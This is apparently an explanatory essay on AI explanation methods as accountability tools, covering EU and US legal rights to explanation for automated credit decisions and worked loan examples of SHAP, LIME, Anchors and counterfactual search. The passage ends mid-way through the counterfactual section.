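# Explanation methods as a tool for AI accountability, and how to compare them across systems

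## What an explanation is and what accountability asks of it

Explanation methods are techniques for working out why an AI system gave a particular output and putting the answer in terms people can follow. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, notes that engineers often design them for other engineers, who use them to find faults in their own models. Lawmakers, auditors and people affected by automated decisions now want to use them to hold organisations to account. Whether the methods suit that purpose depends on what accountability involves and what exactly they explain.

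Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because a statistical model used the applicant's details to produce a score below the bank's cut-off. If a software company built the model, that company is the *provider*. The bank, which uses the model to decide, is the *deployer*, and the applicant is the *affected person*. At least four parties may want to know why the bank refused the loan, and their questions differ.

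The applicant wants to know what counted against them and what to do about it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) say such a person may want to understand the decision, find grounds for contesting it, or learn how to get a better result next time. On contesting a decision, an American participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another pointed out that an explanation might also show that there is nothing to appeal.

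For the bank's own model reviewers, this applicant is one of thousands of cases, and they ask whether the model is sound. They might check whether the data suit the purpose or whether postcode is standing in for ethnicity. O'Shaughnessy describes the ideal in US banking guidance as "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent teams with enough influence to change the model. That guidance dates from 2011 and has been replaced by the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A regulator asks whether the bank's lending as a whole is legal, and often wants the answer before the model goes live. A court has to decide whether the bank wronged this applicant and who should pay. But McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) observe in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that lawyers may also want evidence about the model's general behaviour, since a systematic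 bias would affect how they see a single refusal.

### Accountability as a relationship

The usual definition of accountability in this field comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted to establish whether European Union bodies were accountable, and complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens therefore defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*, such as a court, parliament, audit office, superior or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information to the general public doesn't qualify, because no particular forum has to examine it.

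In the loan case the actor is the bank, perhaps together with the provider, rather than the model. AI systems are not persons with moral standing, as *Follow the Norm* (2026) points out, even though users increasingly treat them as if they could answer for themselves. Finding the responsible human is harder because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. An organisation's conduct results from committees, inherited rules and staff who have since left, and a bought-in model adds the provider's engineers and whoever supplied their data. Courts often avoid the problem by holding the whole organisation to account.

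An explanation of the model clearly helps the bank with explaining, one of Bovens's steps. It also helps with questioning if the forum can test the model with follow-up questions, such as what would have happened had the income been higher, and doesn't have to rely on the bank's press office. It isn't enough for justifying, which requires reasons why the bank ought to decide this way, or for judging, which requires a standard to judge against. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, counts such a standard as an element of accountability in its own right.

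Imposing consequences requires power. Bovens argues that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from merely providing information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction. Bovens leaves a little more room, since ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. On either view the applicant is a weak forum, and even a perfect explanation only informs an applicant who has nobody to take it to. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) treats complaints from below as attempts to create accountability, and organisations may respond by complying, negotiating, deflecting or refusing.

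Before anyone can explain a decision, other things have to be in place, starting with records. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report by a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, points out that a doctor can usually reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis months later, whereas an AI system keeps no records unless someone designed it to. To explain in September why it refused an applicant in March, the bank needs the model and the applicant's data as they were in March. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) calls these records *from* the system, as distinct from records *about* it, such as design notes, risk assessments and training manuals. Its survey of 100 practitioners found that record-keeping is already widespread, and that some employees resist practices that accountability rules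 impose on them.

Someone outside the bank also needs access. O'Shaughnessy warns that when only the developer uses explanations, the same company produces the information, evaluates it and decides what to do about it, so the actor and the forum are the same. An *audit*, an examination of a system against stated criteria, can have the same problem. Organisations may audit themselves or let outsiders do it, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders rarely see the results of internal audits and do not find them credible. Explanation helps an audit but is not essential to it. According to the same paper, auditors can assess a system that is neither transparent nor explainable, as long as the documentation, logs and access exist.

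### What the explanation is about

Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as a description, in terms people can interpret, of how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. To be of use, it should let an observer work out how much a given input mattered. That means answering at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
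- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

A bank may properly rely on income, for example, but it should not weigh it heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for another in the same position. Only the answer to the last question would reveal this inconsistency.

All of this concerns a single decision. Researchers call such explanations *local*. *Global* explanations describe how a model behaves in general, and the two can differ. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts half its weight on income overall, but in one case credit history decides the outcome. An applicant refused because of credit history who received only the overall weights would get the wrong reason for the refusal.

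Global explanations can show differences between models that accuracy scores miss. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks, of different designs, to predict when intensive-care patients could come off a ventilator. Their accuracy was similar, at 86.5% and 87.1%. The researchers then ranked the inputs by influence and found that one network gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender or age, while the other gave more weight to age and gender. They caution against concluding that the first network is less biased, because leaving out a protected characteristic rarely removes bias and can even make it worse. A healthcare regulator could, however, use the comparison to question the developer about the difference.

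A model and its decisions depend on human choices that an analysis of the finished model will not explain. For the loan model, people chose what it should predict (perhaps missed payments within a year rather than total losses), which past borrowers it would learn from, and where to set the cut-off. McDermid and colleagues note that a feature gets its weight because it improved accuracy during training, so asking why that feature *should* matter means asking about decisions people made. An applicant who misses the cut-off by two points could get a flawless explanation of their score and still not know why the cut-off was set there.

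### Explanation, transparency and justification

Transparency is different from explanation, though people often use the words as synonyms. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "transparency" for how people designed, tested and governed a system, and treats how the system reached an output as a separate question. Other writers also count releasing the code as transparency. Under either definition, a system can be highly transparent and still unexplained. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, observe that a complex system may have millions of lines of code and millions of parameters, and that reading them may yield little insight.

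Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that a tester can find out whether race affects a lending model's decisions without seeing inside the model. The tester can submit the same application twice, changing only the race, and compare the results. They regard this as an answer to companies worried about trade secrets. It's a good answer but a limited one, because models can reconstruct sensitive traits from other data, such as shopping patterns, and changing the recorded race then proves little. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want the law to let developers collect sensitive data, but only for testing.

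An explanation gives the causes of a decision, while a justification gives reasons why the decision was right. In one of Górski's illustrations, an applicant's age of 55 contributes 40% towards a rejection. If that figure is accurate, the applicant learns how the refusal came about, but the bank gains no defence. The figure might even be the applicant's best evidence for a discrimination claim. An accurate explanation can therefore show that a decision was unjustified, which is much of its value to a forum.

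Górski thinks refused applicants need a legal justification on top of any technical account, and doubts that the technical account alone helps them much. We expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules, and an argument from them to the outcome, rather than a description of brain activity, and Górski would have banks do the same. This seems right about what applicants can use. But a bank could write an impeccable justification, citing income and existing debts, for a refusal that the model had based on age. Where the law forbids certain grounds, somebody has to examine the model to find the actual cause.

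### The kinds of explanation

An organisation can use a model that people can read, or it can use a complex model and apply a separate method afterwards to produce a *post-hoc explanation*. Feature attributions and counterfactuals are the common post-hoc kinds. Large neural networks, including language models, have introduced other sources of explanation.

- An *interpretable model* is simple enough that its own structure shows how it decides, like a short decision tree. Kim and Doshi-Velez stress that the model and its explanation are then the same thing, so the two cannot contradict each other.
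- A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its influence on the output. For the refused applicant, it might put a large negative number on existing debts and a small positive one on length of employment.
- A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the input would have changed the decision. "With £4,000 less debt, the bank would have approved the loan" is one.
- A language model's own account is text in which the model gives reasons for its answer, including its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before answering. Anyone can read it, but nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer.
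- Readings of internal activity come from researchers who look at the numbers inside a neural network while it runs and try to match patterns in them to recognisable concepts. They do not depend on what the model writes about itself, though they do depend on the researchers' interpretation.

### Explanation beside other tools

Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat explanation as one of three tools for accountability. The other two are theoretical guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that a system has some property, and statistical evidence about a system's overall performance. The loan examples below show how differently the three work.

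| Tool | In the loan case | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Tracing one refusal to a debt the applicant had already repaid | Goals are hard to specify fully and inputs may be wrong | A factor that nobody recorded becomes relevant |
| Statistical evidence | Comparing approval rates for men and women with other factors held equal | People can define good and bad outcomes, and can wait for some bad ones to happen | Someone needs to assign blame for a particular decision |
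| Theoretical guarantee | Building the model so that a higher income alone can never lower the score | People can state the problem and the solution in full | Most real situations, which are too messy to formalise |

Some discrimination shows up only in aggregate. A bank could give each of a thousand refused applicants a sensible-looking explanation and still have a biased lending record. But an applicant can't learn from the aggregate figures whether their own refusal was a mistake.

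Explanations also take engineering effort and sometimes reduce accuracy, so "Accountability of AI Under the Law" argues for requiring them only when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be of some use, and there is reason to suspect one. The last condition is a problem for our applicant, who may have no way of suspecting an error until they see an explanation.

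Kim and Doshi-Velez later added releasing data and code to the list of tools, and they listed interpretable models and post-hoc inspection separately. They define accountability more narrowly than Bovens does, as being able to determine whether a system behaves as promised. On Bovens's account, accountability also requires a forum that can use what such a check finds.

### What to test an explanation for

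An explanation used as evidence before a forum should be true. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches how the model reached its output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought it could be readily measured by treating the explanation as a rule that makes its own predictions, changing the input slightly, and counting how often the rule's predictions still match the system's.

Somebody other than the bank should be able to run such a check. An outsider with *black-box access* can only send inputs and see outputs, while one with *white-box access* can also inspect the model's internals. Kim and Doshi-Velez note that many post-hoc methods need only black-box access, which is encouraging for outside agencies with limited permissions.

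A faithful and checkable explanation can still be useless to the person it concerns. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Edwards and Veale, argues that even a correct attribution is not meaningful to people who cannot use it to challenge the decision or correct an error. An explanation can be used for recourse or for contestability. *Recourse* means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision, and it assumes the original decision was correct. In Górski's example, an applicant cannot become younger but can cancel some credit cards. *Contestability* means being able to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. Someone whose file contains another person's debts needs contestability, because cancelling credit cards would not correct the file.

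A regulator comparing two lenders, or a bank choosing between two providers, also needs to tell whose explanations are better, and that requires a common measure. One candidate is *simulatability*, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the system's behaviour on related inputs. Researchers have proposed other metrics, and O'Shaughnessy reports that they capture different ideas of explainability and tend to give conflicting results.

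## What the law requires organisations to explain

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a fully automated decision about them. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in February 2025 that it did, in a case about a phone contract.

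### The refused phone contract

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated credit assessment had found that CK could not afford the contract. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in the score.

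Winning did not get CK an explanation. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had disclosed nothing new since losing. CK sued again, and this time Vienna's administrative court asked an expert what the company ought to hand over. The expert listed:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
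- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value the company gave CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so CK could check the company's other information.

CK had good reason to check, because the score the company disclosed showed very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had treated CK as unable to pay €10 a month. Even a perfect explanation of the disclosed score would not have explained that profiling. The Vienna court worried that if people could not verify what companies told them, any company could give false information and the right would be useless. It referred the matter to the CJEU.

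The CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. People subject to a fully automated decision may express their point of view and contest the decision, and the Court reasoned that they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The right therefore exists mainly to support contestability, with recourse at most a by-product.

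The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. If the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch, the company would have to explain how the real profiling produced its result and why that result differed from the "equal weighting" result it had given CK.

The Court ruled that an organisation cannot meet its duty to explain by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible. Much of the expert's list is therefore unsuitable to send to a customer. But organisations must still explain complex systems, so a bank that uses a neural network owes its applicants an explanation just as a bank with a simple points table does.

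The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept, as a sufficient explanation, a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. The suggestion does not guarantee that a counterfactual will be enough, however. The Court wants people to understand which of their data the organisation used, and "With €300 more income a month, you would have passed" does not reveal that the applicant's address also counted. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people should understand how the organisation used their data.

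A company that claims trade secrecy can no longer simply refuse access. It must give the material in question to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores the expert wanted. The Court held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

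This arrangement allows the authority or court to check the explanation, but CK may never see the material. It will work only if that body has the time and expertise to compare the explanation with the real procedure. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum or set a numerical test for how accurate or complete an explanation must be.

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority wrote to the financial services section of the national business chamber that the ruling set a high standard (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It said that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and that the answer must address the individual's own case. The authority therefore expects a local explanation, and it warned that breaches could lead to fines.

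### When a score counts as a decision

CK's right depended on there being an automated decision. Credit agencies can argue that they only calculate scores and that their clients make the decisions. The CJEU (2023) had already addressed this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

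The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only if there is a decision, a machine made it alone, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The Court held that calculating a score can itself meet all three conditions if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

The argument I find hardest to resist here concerns who holds the information.

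Because the Court treated the score itself as a decision, the agency owes OQ an explanation. Had the Court treated the score as mere preparation, the agency would have owed none, and the bank could not have given one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates scores. The ruling also makes such scoring unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, national or EU law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

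In the loan example, a credit agency would have to give the applicant an explanation if it calculated the score and the bank nearly always followed it. If a software company sold the model and the bank ran it, the duty would normally fall on the bank, because the bank would be the *controller*, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The bank might then have to explain a model it cannot inspect. A bank whose staff actually reconsider the scores may fall outside these rules.

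National bodies have begun to apply the two rulings. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations. In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published a draft document on the right to an explanation, covering trade secrets and the line between general and specific explanations. The European Commission has proposed rewriting the GDPR article on automated decisions to replace an individual right with conditions under which organisations may automate decisions.

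### Three European rights

Two newer EU laws, the revised Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act, contain their own rights to an explanation. The directive has applied since 20 November 2026, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision using the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
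| Content | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | The assessment itself, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must explain | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The lender | The deployer |

For a refused borrower, the directive is probably the most useful of the three. It covers decisions a loan officer makes after looking at a score, which can fall outside the GDPR right. It also lets the borrower ask for a review of the decision. The lender must explain the decision even if a supplier produced the score, so it has a reason to demand information from that supplier before signing a contract. But directives take effect through national law, and not every country moved early to implement this one.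 The Dutch finance ministry consulted the data protection authority on a draft implementing decree only in January 2026, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Wetgevingstoets concept voor implementatie herziene richtlijn consumentenkrediet* (2026).

Article 86 covers more than the model, since the "main elements of the decision" could include what a human added to the score. However, it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little in consumer lending.

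It is also unclear whether Article 86 has any effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which many older guides say start in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is among the postponed uses.

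Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the July regulation did not postpone. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, everything not listed as an exception applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not listed. Read literally, the timetable means the right already exists. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so a bank could argue that no lending model is legally high-risk until December 2027. Both readings are defensible, and an applicant refused a loan would do better to start with the other two rights.

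One of the postponed duties requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Until that duty applies, a bank that must give its customers an explanation has to get the necessary information from its provider by contract.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American rules on explaining credit refusals apply whether or not a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them. It cannot merely say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. These *adverse action notices* are short. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to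 say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short.

The commentary describes two ways a lender that uses a scoring system can choose which reasons to give. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants, and report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. It may use other methods if they give substantially similar results.

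These two methods can disagree. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for credit history. Applicants who only just passed average 25 and 18, so the shortfalls are 5 and 8, and credit history is the main reason for the denial. All applicants together average 35 and 19, so the shortfalls are 15 and 9, and income is the main reason, though the model and the applicant are the same. A lender that gave only one reason could truthfully give either, and the choice would affect what the applicant believes went wrong.

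The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, said in a 2022 circular that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that lenders relying on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau said that ticking the closest reason on its sample form is not enough if that isn't the real reason. Circulars are guidance that the bureau can withdraw, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

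The American notice is easier to obtain than the European explanation but gives less detail. An American applicant does not have to show that the decision was fully automated, but may learn only that "income" was a problem. A European applicant might learn how much more income would have changed the result, if the explanation takes the form the CJEU has hinted at.

Britain has kept a version of the European approach, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions in more circumstances than before, with tighter limits for sensitive data. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the outcome. The data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), consulted on draft guidance about the new provisions from March to May 2026.

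### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. Failure to explain the algorithm was at most part of the case.

A French human rights organisation complained about Uber on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL, the French regulator, worked with the Dutch authority on the case and summarises the decision in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's software deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without human review, and drivers could not earn through the platform while their accounts were blocked. The breach described in the summary was the complete absence of human involvement, which an excellent explanation would not have fixed.

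PPC Land, drawing on the Dutch authority's statement, describes a separate finding that Uber did not adequately inform drivers about how it took these decisions. The published summary does not divide the fine between the two findings. Uber is appealing. A spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said that company policy includes human reviews, according to Sterling's (2026) Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

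An earlier case against Uber led to a much smaller penalty but is more relevant to explanation. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court held in April 2023 that the company's human reviews were merely symbolic and that trade secrets do not justify withholding information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions. Uber did not provide the explanation the court had demanded, and in October the court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day.

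### Whether technical explanations meet these duties

Several researchers, for different reasons, doubt that a bank can meet its legal duties by applying a standard explanation method to its model. Engineers tend to assume that it can.

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines what European law requires of explanation methods under data protection law, product safety and liability law, and the duty of company directors to check whether advice is plausible. Each area requires different properties, so a method suitable for one may not suit another. The paper concludes that current methods do not fully meet the requirements, especially on correctness and on indicating how confident anyone should be in the explanation. The CJEU's later judgment in CK's case makes correctness more pressing, because an organisation that must explain the procedure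 "actually applied" takes a legal risk if it relies on an approximation whose errors it cannot estimate.

Górski calls it a "regulatory fiction" that technical explanations satisfy legal duties to explain, and wants refused applicants to get a legal justification as well. This objection would apply even if the methods were perfectly correct. It goes too far as a reading of the GDPR right, because the CJEU required the company to explain the procedure and principles applied to the data, not to prove that the refusal was justified. But the Court also said that the explanation must enable people to contest the decision, so even an accurate list of weights would fail if it gave an applicant no grounds to contest the refusal.

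The disagreement is therefore partly about which failure is worse. Fresz and colleagues worry about explanations that misdescribe the model, while Górski worries about explanations that are no use as reasons. CK's explanation seems to have failed in both ways. The phrase "equal weighting" gave CK no grounds for a challenge, and the score that came with it contradicted the refusal.

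## How the main explanation methods work

A bank that has to explain a refusal can choose from several well-known methods. Depending on the method, the explanation is a list of numbers, a rule, a "what if" statement or a graph. The differences are easiest to see on a model small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a bank's model has two inputs, income and debt, each with two possible values. The model produces a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.45.

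| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| **Good income** | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Low income** | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The applicant has a low income and high debt, so the bank refuses the loan. Anyone with one of the other three profiles would get it.

High debt lowers the score by 0.2 for someone with a good income, but by 0.4 for someone with a low one. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and it is the main reason the methods give different numbers for the same refusal.

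### Shapley values and SHAP

An auditor might first ask how much each input had to do with the refusal. Changing one input at a time seems to answer this, but the result depends on the order. Suppose the auditor starts from the best profile, which scores 0.8, and moves to the applicant's profile in two steps:

| Order | Effect of low income | Effect of high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income changes first | 0.8 to 0.5: −0.3 | 0.5 to 0.1: −0.4 |
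| Debt changes first | 0.6 to 0.1: −0.5 | 0.8 to 0.6: −0.2 |
| Average | −0.4 | −0.3 |

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory and originally divided a team's winnings among its members, are the averages in the last row. Low income gets −0.4 and high debt gets −0.3, and together they account for the whole fall of 0.7. For any number of inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

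Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a group of inputs that already have the applicant's values, and *v(S)* is the model's score with the other inputs still at their starting values. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when input *i* also switches to the applicant's value. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, every fraction is one half, so income gets ½(0.5 − 0.8) + ½(0.1 − 0.6) = −0.4.

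Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the popular method SHAP on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: they add up to the model's output, they are zero for an absent input, and they never fall for an input whose contribution rises.

Because SHAP values add up, the applicant might mistake them for the effects of changing each input. Clearing the debt would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4, although the SHAP value for debt is −0.3. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) points out that SHAP values match the effects of changing an input if the model is *additive*, meaning that it has no interactions between inputs. In the paper's heart-disease example, the SHAP values for age rise with age across a group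 of similar patients, yet a higher age lowers the predicted risk for one of them.

Exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every extra input. The loan model has 4, a model with ten inputs has 1,024, and one with thirty has over a billion. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation method, tests a sample of the combinations and uses regression to estimate the Shapley values. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a limit of 1,024 combinations covered every combination for datasets with up to ten inputs, but less than 2% of them for a German credit dataset with sixteen inputs.

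A faster version, TreeSHAP, works only on models made of decision trees and needs access to the trees themselves. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) therefore classes Kernel SHAP as suitable for any model and TreeSHAP as not. An outside auditor with black-box access has to use the slower Kernel SHAP, while the bank can run TreeSHAP.

Someone also has to choose the starting point, or *baseline*. The loan model cannot run without a figure for debt, so "leaving out" debt means replacing it with another value. The calculation above used the value from the best profile, so it explained why the applicant scored lower than an ideal customer. A different comparison can change the main reason, as it can with the two American ways of choosing reasons for a refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and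 Burakov, 2026) gives a simulated example. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes the general point that the formula is unique but can be applied to a model in more than one way.

Analysts often use a set of past applicants as the baseline. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that, for the common version of SHAP, this is the same as repeating the calculation above with each past applicant as the baseline and averaging the results.

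Filling in values one at a time can create applicants who could not exist. For example, a credit card's balance, its limit and the percentage of the limit in use have to agree, because any two of these values determine the third. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat all three as a single input.

To run SHAP, an auditor needs some baseline data and a way to submit made-up profiles and see their scores, which usually requires the bank's cooperation. If the bank revealed only approvals and refusals, coded as 1 and 0, SHAP would assign −0.5 each to income and debt, and the auditor could no longer tell that income had lowered the score more.

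### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, take a different approach. Their method, LIME, assumes that even a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one applicant, and fits a simple model to that neighbourhood. It has three steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file and get the model's score for each.
2. Give each copy a weight that falls as the copy becomes less like the original.
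3. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that comes as close as possible to those scores, with the heavily weighted copies counting most.

In symbols, the third step chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where *f* is the bank's model, *z* is an altered copy and *π* is its weight. The analyst also sets a limit on how many inputs *g* may use.

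The loan model allows only four different copies of the applicant's file. Suppose the unaltered file gets a weight of 1, a file with one change gets ½, and the file with both changes gets ¼. The best fit then gives low income an effect of −0.43 and high debt an effect of −0.33. It estimates the applicant's score at 0.12 instead of the model's 0.1, and the best profile's score at 0.89 instead of 0.8. The fit is less accurate for the best profile because that file had the lowest weight.

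These figures depend on the weights, which the loan model does not determine. Equal weights would give −0.4 and −0.3, the same as the Shapley values. If the weights fell very steeply with distance, the results would approach −0.5 and −0.4, the effects of changing income alone and debt alone. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression as LIME, with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to make the result estimate Shapley values.

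LIME can help an auditor see which inputs matter for files similar to a given one. It needs only black-box access, but it has to query the model many times. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of an input to explain one prediction, which took under three seconds on a laptop but would be impractical through a bank's online application form.

A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94% of the time, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them from the atheism group. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would probably have passed the classifier.

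LIME's weighted sum cannot represent interactions, so it cannot show that low income and high debt together are worse than their separate effects added up. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model behaves irregularly even close to the applicant, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. An analyst can at least check how well the sum fits the model's outputs for the altered copies, and should report the result with the explanation.

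### Anchors

SHAP and LIME explain the score, but the applicant cares about the refusal, which would have been the same with a score of 0.44 or 0.1. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a method that instead looks for a rule that is enough to settle the decision, whatever the rest of the file contains.

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. After each addition, it draws random files that satisfy the rule and calculates the share for which the decision stays the same. This share is the rule's *precision*. The search stops when the precision is very likely to have reached a chosen level, such as 95%. If several rules qualify, the method selects the one that applies to the most people.

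Neither "low income" nor "high debt" alone is an anchor for this refusal, because the bank approves applicants who have only one of them. The anchor would need both conditions: *if income is low and debt is high, refuse*. For a successful applicant with a good income and high debt, "good income" is enough on its own. Anchors therefore handles the interaction better than LIME does, but it doesn't show how far the applicant was from passing.

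Ribeiro and colleagues also ran the method on a model that predicted which loans on the website Lending Club would go bad. A credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. Cases near the boundary between the two predictions tend to need longer rules. For people with scores between 649 and 699, the rule for predicting a good loan also included the size of the loan.

Because a precision of 95% allows exceptions, anchors can contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated the original experiments and found, on all three datasets, pairs of anchors that could apply to the same person and predict opposite outcomes. Refused applicants who compared their explanations with an approved applicant's might reasonably conclude that the bank was breaking its own rules. Random sampling adds to the uncertainty. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic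 XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) gave both LIME and Anchors the lowest mark for stability on a five-point scale, although these marks are expert judgements rather than measurements.

### Counterfactual search

An anchor names facts that were enough for the refusal. A counterfactual names a change that would have prevented it. If *x* is the applicant's file, *x′* is an altered file and *d* measures the distance between them, the task is to

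$$\text{minimise } d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \geq 0.45$$

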